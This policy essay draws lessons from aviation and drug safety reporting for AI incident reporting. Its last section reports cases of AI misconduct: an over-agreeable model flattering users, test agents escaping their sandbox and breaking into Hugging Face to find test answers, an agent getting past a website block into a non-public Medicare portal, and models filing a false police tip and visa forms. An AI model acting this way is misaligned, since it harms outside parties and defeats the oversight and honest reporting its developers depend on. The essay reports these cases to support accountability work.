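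Many airlines also download data from their aircraft after ordinary flights. The data show, for example, how often crews approach a runway too fast, even when they didn't notice or didn't report it. Since 2007, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has pooled these data with employees' reports from many airlines. MITRE removes the names and looks for patterns, and an airline can compare its own rate of unstable approaches with the average for the others. An AI equivalent would pool counts from developers' session logs to help them judge how common a fault was, even if no employee had reported it.

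EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation staff to report safety occurrences and protects those who do. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report specified occurrences within 72 hours of learning about them. Their employer then has 72 hours to notify the authority. If the employer identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

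The regulation requires a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for decisions that fit their training and experience, but still answer for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff because of their reports, except for the most serious misconduct. Governments may not start proceedings over unintentional violations that they know about only from a report. National criminal law still applies, however, so prosecutors in some member states can pursue a pilot after a fatal mistake. The EU's approach suggests that AI legislators can make reports compulsory and still protect the people who file them.

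### Did protected reporting make flying safer?

A count of voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because it also depends on how much of it people report. If $E$ events occur and people report a share $s$ of them, the number of reports is $R = E \times s$. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses in a year and report 30% of them, which gives 300 reports. If only 200 reports arrive the following year, the count fits either a fall in near misses to about 667 or a fall in the share reported to 20%.

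This happened to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators. Reports to the programme fell during 2025, and the foundation's possible reasons included winter weather early in the year and better training (AIN, 2025). According to AIN, a drop in participation seemed more likely, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* nevertheless called the decline an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but said the foundation would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

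The number of reports also depends on how much flying there is. NASA's intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 reports to 65,656, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground. Who files the reports also affects what NASA hears about. In June 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 48% of the reports, while mechanics filed 2.4%.

Accident figures have the opposite problem. They are reliable, but their improvement has too many possible causes. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits a joint programme with industry along with new aircraft, regulations and other work. No US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and the Washington collision. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines installed equipment that warns of other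 aircraft. After TWA 514, the FAA also required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Those devices could have reduced crashes like TWA 514 even without any reports to NASA.

Formal evaluations have not solved this problem. In 1979 an advisory committee asked the FAA and aviation organisations whether ASRS had improved safety. According to Eisenbraun, the organisations named significant benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. The pilots' organisations had an interest in defending a scheme that protected their members. The committee concluded that the system had met its aim of increasing the flow of information, which is a finding about reporting rather than accidents. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

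Strong evidence shows that protected reporting produces detailed accounts and that some of them lead to repairs. It is reasonable to infer that some repairs prevented accidents, because a clearer chart, for example, removes a known cause of crashes into mountains. No evaluation has shown how large that effect is, or how much of it depends on the waiver.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Pilots and controllers can report only what they see. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened partly because pilots lacked information that Boeing had. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots if a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

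| Date | Before or after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Before | Boeing gives MCAS more power and asks the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agrees |
| November 2016 | Before | Boeing's chief technical pilot sees in a simulator that MCAS also operates at low speeds. He does not tell the FAA officials who decide on pilot training |
| May 2017 | Release | Airlines begin flying the aircraft |
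| August 2017 | After | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreeing sensors does not work on most of the aircraft. It plans a fix for 2020 and tells neither the FAA nor airlines |
| 29 October 2018 | After | A Lion Air flight crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
| 10 November 2018 | After | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines by name |
| December 2018 | After | An FAA analysis estimates that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The aircraft keep flying |
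| 10 March 2019 | After | An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashes, killing 157 people |
| 13 March 2019 | After | The FAA grounds the aircraft |

The faulty alert is the clearest example of a post-release finding that a manufacturer did not share. Boeing had concluded that the fault did not affect safety. Indonesian investigators later listed it as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash, because a working alert could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight also contributed to the reporting failure. They regained control and landed after the aircraft behaved dangerously, but left important symptoms out of their maintenance entry.

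After the Lion Air crash, an American captain complained to ASRS that the 737 MAX manual was inadequate. He could warn others that pilots lacked information but could not provide the missing information himself.

Protection from fines would probably not have changed Boeing's decision about MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which initially ordered 150 of the aircraft, a discount of $1 million on each if its pilots needed simulator training. A full account of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. The FAA could not waive this commercial cost, which is similar to the lost sales an AI developer fears.

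Boeing did not settle the criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA until January 2021. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, though most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Congress had already passed a law in December 2020 requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS.

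### Aviation's safe harbour for companies

Aviation also has a protected channel for companies, which is a closer precedent for most AI proposals than ASRS. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline that finds its own violation can tell the regulator, stop the violation, correct the cause and usually avoid a fine. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) sets out similar arrangements for manufacturers. It took effect ten months before Boeing discovered the faulty alert. The FAA later said that the alert had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. Boeing could therefore probably have used the programme, but it did not.

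A company gets less certainty from this programme than a pilot gets from reporting to NASA. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA need not grant leniency in return for a disclosure, and can shut a company down if it decides that the disclosure reveals a lack of competence. The company also reports under its own name, directly to the agency that can punish it. An AI developer would face much the same choice if its regulator offered leniency case by case.

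The programme can also be too lenient. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It should have grounded them at once, but an FAA supervisor let it fly them on about 1,450 more flights over the next nine days. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. Congress later required a supervisor to approve each disclosure after an inspector's first review, according to statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. That requirement might not have helped in the Southwest case, because a supervisor had allowed the flights. Congress also ordered the Transportation Department's inspector general to study whether the FAA reviewed disclosures thoroughly before closing them.

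### What would carry over to AI

A waiver is worth less to an AI developer than to a pilot. A pilot who strays into controlled airspace knows that a controller has probably seen the aircraft on radar. Reporting takes little time, drives away no customers and may save the pilot's licence. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader named Justin Flores points out that an AI oversight body would have no equivalent of radar.

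A waiver would mean even less to the developer's engineers, who do not need a government licence that a regulator could suspend. They are more likely to fear dismissal, so the EU's just-culture rules would suit them better than the American waiver.

The FAA could also credibly promise to waive penalties because it controlled them. A US testing institute that received AI reports, as NASA does for aviation, could not waive a fine under California or New York law. Accascina supports the SAFE proposal for an AI findings exchange but notes that it includes no body like NASA. Companies would be at the centre of the exchange, and governments would take part only as observers.

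Airlines share much more of their working environment than AI developers do. They use the same runways, charts, radio phrases and controllers, so one corrected chart protects every crew that flies the approach. NASA issued 1,556 alerts between 2014 and 2023, and only 23% concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines. Most of the others dealt with airports, navigation, air traffic control and hazards to flight. AI developers do share some things, such as open-source tools and training methods, and a single warning about those could work nearly as well.

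Aircraft also change slowly. Airlines fly the same type for decades, so a lesson from 1979 can still be useful, and a database becomes more valuable as it grows. Developers replace AI models within months, so an old report may describe a model that nobody runs any more. NASA's five-day screening would be fast enough for AI, but publishing a record after six months would often be too late. Developers can make repairs faster, because they can update a hosted model for every customer in a day, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

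Anonymity would be the hardest feature to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, and the 1976 agreement also kept the airline and aircraft model confidential. If the two engineers had reported the deletions before launch, NASA's analysts could have removed their names, their employer and the name of the product. The rivals would still have learned that full disks can lead an agent to delete backups. But the engineers' manager would have recognized the incident in the published lesson and known which two people had probably reported it.

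## Medicines: what compulsory reporting achieved

Drug companies must tell regulators, usually within 15 days, about serious side effects that emerge after a medicine goes on sale. Regulators have used these reports, along with voluntary ones from doctors and patients, to rewrite warnings and take hundreds of medicines off the market. But regulators never hear about most side effects, largely because doctors do not report them, and reports alone cannot show how common a side effect is. AI developers could supply better figures from their usage records. Most governments, though, cannot order an AI developer to stop selling a model, a power they do have over drugs.

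### What companies must send

Suppose a man starts taking a new diabetes drug and has a stroke a month later. His doctor can tell the company, or report the stroke to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through MedWatch, a voluntary scheme that patients can also use. American doctors have no general duty to report a drug's side effects, but the company must act once it hears of the stroke from anyone. Britain's Yellow Card, a scheme similar to MedWatch, began in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

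eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the American rule, covers any harmful event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". The company has 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label (its official product information) does not mention it, or mentions only a milder form. The company must also investigate and send anything new it learns within another 15 days.

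The definition applies regardless of cause, so a company cannot leave out the stroke by blaming the patient's age. Under a similar rule, the developer of the coding agent could not ignore a customer's lost files even if its support staff blamed her settings.

The report form includes the dose, the patient's other medicines and medical history, whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether they came back when the patient took it again. In a single case, these details are often the best clues to whether the drug caused the symptoms. California's AI law, by contrast, requires only a short statement of what happened.

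| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports | Serious and unexpected events, within 15 days | All serious suspected reactions, within 15 days; non-serious ones in the EU, within 90 |
| Periodic reports | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year | Usually every six months for the first two years on sale, yearly for the next two, then every three years |
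| Main database | FAERS, now moving into a new system called AEMS | EudraVigilance |
| Powers over the product | Require a label change, a study or a plan to control risks; withdraw approval | Change, suspend or revoke the authorisation; require a study |

Companies have to look for patterns across cases to write their periodic reports. In the EU, they must also weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, using everything they have learned about it. In the US, they must list what they have done about side effects since the last report, such as changing a label or starting a study.

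The American rule gives companies one modest protection by letting them deny that a report is an admission that the drug caused the harm. Patients can still sue, so a similar clause in an AI reporting law would take little away from victims.

Regulators can afford to receive a large number of reports. The FDA says it processed about 6 million a year on all the products it regulates, using seven databases that cost about $37 million a year to run. That is roughly $6 a report, though this does not cover all the staff who assess them. In March 2026 the agency began merging the databases into AEMS, which will publish reports in real time instead of every quarter. The published reports will name the drug but keep the names of patients, doctors and hospitals confidential. Mondaq's *FDA in Flux* (2026) warns that publishing reports before anyone has reviewed them could distort the picture of a drug's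 safety and help lawyers build cases against its maker.

### How a signal emerges from reports

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a product may cause a harm and warrants investigation. The law requires the FDA to screen its database every two weeks and publish potential signals every quarter, according to the agency's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

One standard test is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs:

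$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here $a$ is the number of reports on the drug that mention the event, and $b$ is the number that do not. For all other drugs, $c$ and $d$ are the same two counts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports on the new diabetes drug mention a stroke, compared with 200 of 40,000 reports on other drugs. The ratio is 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

If strokes made up the same share of reports for this drug as for the others, there would be 5 stroke reports instead of 30, so the ratio is 6. Analysts often treat a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and the chi-squared value, which measures how poorly chance explains the pattern, is at least 4. The chi-squared value here is about 109.

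But a ratio of 6 does not show that the drug causes strokes. Diabetes makes strokes more likely, so even a harmless diabetes drug would attract reports of them. A newspaper story about one patient might lead other doctors to report strokes they would otherwise have ignored. The same stroke can also enter the database more than once if the doctor, the patient and the company all report it. The FDA warns that many reports are duplicates or incomplete, and that nobody has medically confirmed their contents.

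The ratio also doesn't measure how common strokes are, because the 1,000 is a count of reports, not patients. Thirty strokes in a month would be alarming among 10,000 patients but far fewer than doctors would normally expect among 10 million diabetics. The ratio can fall while the danger stays the same. If another 2,000 patients report nausea, strokes will make up 30 of 3,000 reports and the ratio will drop to 2.

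### Most reactions go unreported

Under-reporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) covers every study they could find that had measured it. These studies looked intensively for side effects in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had been reported to the official scheme. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, the median rate of under-reporting was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

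Serious reactions went unreported only slightly less often than reactions in general. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. In another 19 studies, each of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85%.

If 94% of strokes went unreported, the 30 reports would represent 500 strokes. The total would be about 167 if 82% went unreported, and 1,500 if 98% did. The median is not a reliable way to correct the count for a particular drug, because the studies differed widely in method and setting.

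Reporting rates for severe skin reactions can vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a sometimes fatal drug reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. This shows that high reporting rates are possible, although a single centre may be unusually diligent.

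Doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions because they forget, lack time, do not know how to use the reporting system or are unsure that the drug caused the reaction, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

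Companies never hear about most of these reactions, so Hazell and Shakir's 94% under-reporting figure is only weak evidence that companies disobey the law. It is strong evidence that a reporting duty on companies cannot capture reactions that nobody tells them about. AI developers are better placed because they can see many failures in their own records.

### Which evidence leads to action

Despite these gaps, reports have often been enough to remove a drug. Onakpoya and colleagues identified 462 medicines that regulators or companies withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. For 71% of them, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports or evidence of similar strength. The proportion was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s but only 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008. Regulators seem to be relying more on formal studies, though the 2000–2008 group contained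 just 26 drugs.

Reports also lead to milder measures, such as new warnings. *Evaluation of FDA Safety-Related Drug Label Changes in 2010* (Lester et al., 2013) found that reports supplied the evidence for just over half of the label changes, and clinical trials for about a sixth. These figures support a legal duty to report, but they do not show how many reports a regulator must read for each useful one. A study that starts with withdrawn drugs also cannot count false alarms.

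Withdrawals have been slow and uneven. The median gap between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to faster decisions. Some delay is reasonable, because a regulator that acts on a false alarm takes a useful drug away from patients. The differences between countries are harder to justify. Only 43 of the 462 withdrawn drugs came off the market worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

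### Why rofecoxib stayed on sale

In 1999 Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older ones. In March 2000 Merck learned that, in a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, more people had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, an older drug. The article on the trial, published that November, listed 17 heart attacks for rofecoxib and 4 for naproxen. It left out three more in the rofecoxib group that Merck had reported to the FDA in October.

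The FDA therefore had fuller figures than the doctors who read the article, but it and Merck did not agree on a new label until April 2002. Merck argued that the difference in heart attacks arose because naproxen protected patients' hearts, not because rofecoxib harmed them. The trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. The new label described the heart attacks under "precautions" instead of in the more prominent warnings section.

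Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that patients taking it had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo. The drug had earned $2.5 billion the year before. Researchers led by David Graham, an FDA scientist, estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That range depends on applying risks from a few studies to everyone who took the drug.

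Better use of existing data could have brought the decision forward. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004) combined the trials in the order they finished and concluded that the extra risk of heart attack was clear by the end of 2000. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits against Merck to study two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Merck's analysis in April 2001 had found significantly more deaths among patients on rofecoxib, but Psaty and Kronmal say the company did not give that analysis to the FDA promptly. Merck disputed their account.

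Individual reports were a poor way to find this harm. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so a doctor had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Reports work much better for rare and striking conditions, such as sudden liver failure in a young adult. Many AI failures, including the deleted backups, are more like the heart attacks because customers can easily mistake them for ordinary mishaps.

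In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes for safety reasons and to require studies after approval. It also told the agency to build a system that searches medical records for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports.

### Counting patients instead of reports

The FDA responded by creating Sentinel, a network of insurers and other organisations that hold health records. When the agency wants to check a possible safety problem, it sends each partner the same computer program. The partners run it on their own records and return mostly totals, so the FDA does not need a central file of patients' histories.

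In July 2023 the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. In January 2024 it said the reports often contained too little information to show a clear link. It then combined data from 91 trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk (FDA, 2026).

Sentinel's partners supplied records on about 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug and 1.08 million who had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives adjusted rates of 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 patients a year on GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 on SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk in the two groups over time, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08), so the data are consistent with anything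 from a 19% lower risk to an 8% higher risk on GLP-1 drugs. Counting reports could not have produced these figures, because reports leave out patients who took the drug without coming to harm.

In January 2026 the FDA asked the makers of three weight-loss drugs to remove warnings about suicidal thoughts from their labels. The labels had carried the warnings since approval because of problems with older weight-loss medicines. The drugs were cleared using records, which matters to a company that fears every report will count against it. But insurance claims usually show self-harm only if it led to treatment, and they are a poor record of patients' thoughts. The investigation also took two and a half years, longer than many AI models stay in use.

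### Permission to keep selling

A drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine. In the United States, the FDA may withdraw that approval if the company fails to keep records of side effects or report them. The company could then lose all its sales of the drug, whereas the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Regulators also check how companies handle reports, even when nobody has accused them of hiding anything. Companies must keep their records for ten years, and FDA inspectors can compare those records with what the agency received. In the EU, each company must appoint a qualified person to be responsible for its safety system, which inspectors can examine.

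FDA inspected Novo Nordisk's American business in early 2025. According to the agency's *Warning Letter* (2026), the company's written procedures let staff reject a report if the person making it thought the drug had not caused the harm. For this reason, staff rejected the case of a customer who was disabled by a stroke. They set aside other reports, including one of a death, for lacking details that identified the patient, but inspectors found those details in the company's own files.

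Novo Nordisk noticed part of the problem itself in April 2024, but closed its internal investigation that December without confirming that it had sent the missing reports. In another case, a doctor told a company representative that a patient taking semaglutide had died by suicide. The company had still not reported the death when the FDA wrote to it in March 2026, more than a year after the inspection. Some reports were more than 800 days late, according to BioSpace's *Novo Hit With FDA Warning Letter for Unreported Ozempic Safety Signals* (2026).

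The FDA concluded that the violations suggested "systemic failures". Novo Nordisk (2026) replied that patient safety was a top priority and that it had acted on the inspectors' observations. The episode offers evidence both against and for a legal duty. One of the world's largest drug companies broke a long-standing rule even though it risked losing its permission to sell, but without inspectors the authorities might never have known about the violations.

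### What happens to companies that don't report

In its letter to Novo Nordisk, the FDA gave the company 15 business days to explain how it would prevent further violations and warned that it might take regulatory action. It did not impose a fine. Failing to report is a prohibited act under federal law, so prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

Penalties for failing to report safety data have varied enormously. In 1985 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to failing to tell the FDA about deaths and illnesses linked to its arthritis drug Oraflex, and was fined $25,000. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to leaving safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia out of reports to the agency, and paid about $243 million for that offence as part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other misconduct. For certain medicines, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover.

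Withdrawing approval is the strongest penalty, but regulators have good reason not to use it against a drug that many patients need. In the same letter, the FDA asked Novo Nordisk to contact the FDA's own drug-shortages staff before doing anything that might interrupt supplies. A government would face a similar problem if hospitals and banks came to depend on one AI model, so it would also need smaller penalties that it was willing to use.

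Companies can also report on time and still mislead the regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported. An AI developer could do the same by describing deleted backups as a storage error. Inspectors would need the original session records to detect this.

### Without licences or doctors

AI models usually need no licence before release, so most governments have none to revoke. The EU is a partial exception because, under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. Elsewhere, a regulator might be able to act against a particular use of a model. Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing authorities could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal, and that reviewing their powers would show where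 governments need new ones. For example, a health regulator can already act against an unsafe medical device that uses AI, but it has no authority over a coding agent in an accountant's office.

Frequent updates also make reports on AI harder to combine than reports on a medicine, which keeps the same active ingredient for decades. Analysts who pool reports on every version of an AI agent could count a fault that no longer exists, but separating the reports by version might leave too few cases to show a pattern.

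AI also has no equivalent of doctors, who examine patients, recognise illnesses and do not work for the drug's maker. The closest substitutes are customers' technicians and outside security researchers. Since even doctors miss or ignore most reportable reactions, a government that relied on AI users to volunteer reports should expect very few.

### Session logs as denominators

In other respects AI should be easier to monitor than medicines. Suppose the coding agent ran 30 million sessions in a month and deleted backups in 750 of them. The developer can calculate the rate, which is 1 in 40,000. If every deletion occurred in the 300,000 sessions (1%) where the disk was full, the rate was 1 in 400 in those sessions and zero in the rest. This comparison suggests the cause, and the developer can make it without waiting for complaints.

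The developer can test its explanation by running the agent again on a full disk. Doctors can rarely run a similar test, because giving a patient the suspected drug again may be dangerous.

Much of the technology for this kind of monitoring exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while people are using them. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying commercial technology. But Ansari warns that these tools work only if the company running the model cooperates, and notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a model's training.

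Sentinel's design would reduce the privacy problem. A regulator could ask all five developers in the backup case how many sessions ran on a full disk and in how many of those the agent deleted files outside its task. Each developer would run the same query on its own logs and return two numbers. If one reported such deletions in 750 of 300,000 sessions and another in none of 200,000, the regulator would know which company to call first without seeing any customer's files.

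Drug regulators get Sentinel's figures mainly from insurers and health organisations, which did not make the drug. AI developers would be reporting on their own products, so inspectors would have to rerun some of the log queries themselves. Regulators would also still need customers' reports to judge the harm, because the logs do not record it. When customers run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer usually has no logs, and regulators would have to rely on what those customers chose to report.

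## What AI companies have reported, to whom and how late

Since April 2025, AI companies have disclosed harmful product behaviour, misuse by attackers and break-ins by their own agents. No US or Australian reporting law appears to have required any of these disclosures. Where the dates are known, the companies told the people affected within about a month of noticing the problem, but they sometimes took months to notice it. Most of the known cases happened while companies were training or testing models. These cases are good evidence of how companies handle bad news, but weaker evidence of what happens when a product fails while a customer is using it.

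A dash in the table means that no date is publicly established.

| Case | Before or after release | Event | Company noticed | Those affected told | Government told | Made public | Found first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o update | After | 25 April 2025 | 27 April | 29 April, by public post | — | 29 April; full review 2 May | Users and OpenAI |
| Espionage using Claude | After | September 2025 | Mid-September | Within about 10 days | Within about 10 days | 13 November 2025 | Anthropic |
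| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Before | January 2026 | August | — | — | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Unclear | May 2026 | — | — | — | 4 September, by outsiders | Unclear; OpenAI knew before outsiders published |
| Medicare portal | Probably before | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face breach | Before | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July | By 21 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's date unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
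| False police tip | Released model in a test | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Visa forms | In a test | May and August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Epoch AI website | Unclear | October 2026 | — | — | — | November 2026 | — |

### Failures in released products

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it far too agreeable. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Users posted examples over the weekend, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May it published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

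OpenAI disclosed in its review that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the results of its standard tests and a trial with users looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured excessive agreement. OpenAI said a likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited this behaviour.

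That is close to the admission that lawyers for the coding agent's developer would want to keep out of a report, and OpenAI made it without a safe harbour. OpenAI had less to lose than the developer would, because millions of people had already seen the fault, but it still faced legal risk. In November 2025, seven lawsuits accused it of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. The lawsuits concern the model as a whole, not just this update, but they might well lead another company's lawyers to advise it to publish less.

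Anthropic reported a case of misuse. In mid-September 2025, it detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public two months later. Most supporters of reporting want this order, with victims and officials informed before everyone else. The case was also easier for a company to disclose than a fault of its own, since Anthropic could present itself as having caught the attackers.

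In a smaller case, a journalist and a government agency gave other businesses a usable warning about an ordinary product failure. On 10 August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a customer's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, published a warning that linked the case to its existing advice that agents may find shortcuts their users never approved (ASD, 2026).

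### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards off. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

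Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement by the time it published a notice on 16 July, but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

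OpenAI gave notice five days after the victim did, but it had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to, and agents leaving each other messages. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service. The people handling the incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. They made repairs, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Each was a near miss of the kind that GovAI wants developers to report. An outside body that received these reports might have asked why the tests were still running. It could also have filed them without acting, as the FAA did with reports about helicopters near Washington.

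Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to a misconfigured environment that another company ran. It also mentions a separate incident, reported by Britain's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

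Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the nonprofit that was investigating the incidents, and discovered a fourth break-in. According to SecurityWeek, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January, about seven months before Anthropic noticed.

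In October the company disclosed a different kind of failure, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted one incomplete visa application in May, and Aydogan reports that 19 more followed in August. The department processed none of them.

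In a separate test, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to remember someone near the scene, but a spam filter caught it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian article that draws on Bloomberg, identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had been selling that model since October 2025, so customers could have been running agents with the same tendency without Anthropic knowing. A law that covered only incidents outside the company would not cover this one, even though the model was already on the market.

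### Was the Medicare agent a released product?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. When a website blocked its request for some data, it got into non-public parts of an old statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the access to 18 June. The agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but the government believes it did not access anyone's personal data.

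OpenAI was most likely training the model at the time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October, and the precautions he described were for training and tests. A released model is still possible, but no account describes a customer using one, and a review of training would not normally include customer sessions.

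The delay shows only how OpenAI monitored its own training, where it controlled the computers and could read every record. OpenAI would have less access to events on a customer's computers, so the company might have taken longer to notice an agent doing the same thing there.

OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing a general address where researchers report security flaws. Staff check the inbox once a day, according to Infobae, citing Reuters. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had known about the breach for around three weeks when they met, but it is not clear whether Altman knew.

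### Most of the delay came before anyone noticed

Hoefer suggests recording separately when an incident happens, when it is detected and when others are told. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 30 to tell the government. In the police tip case, Anthropic took 72 days to notice and another 9 to tell the police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". However, about nine-tenths of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed the incident.

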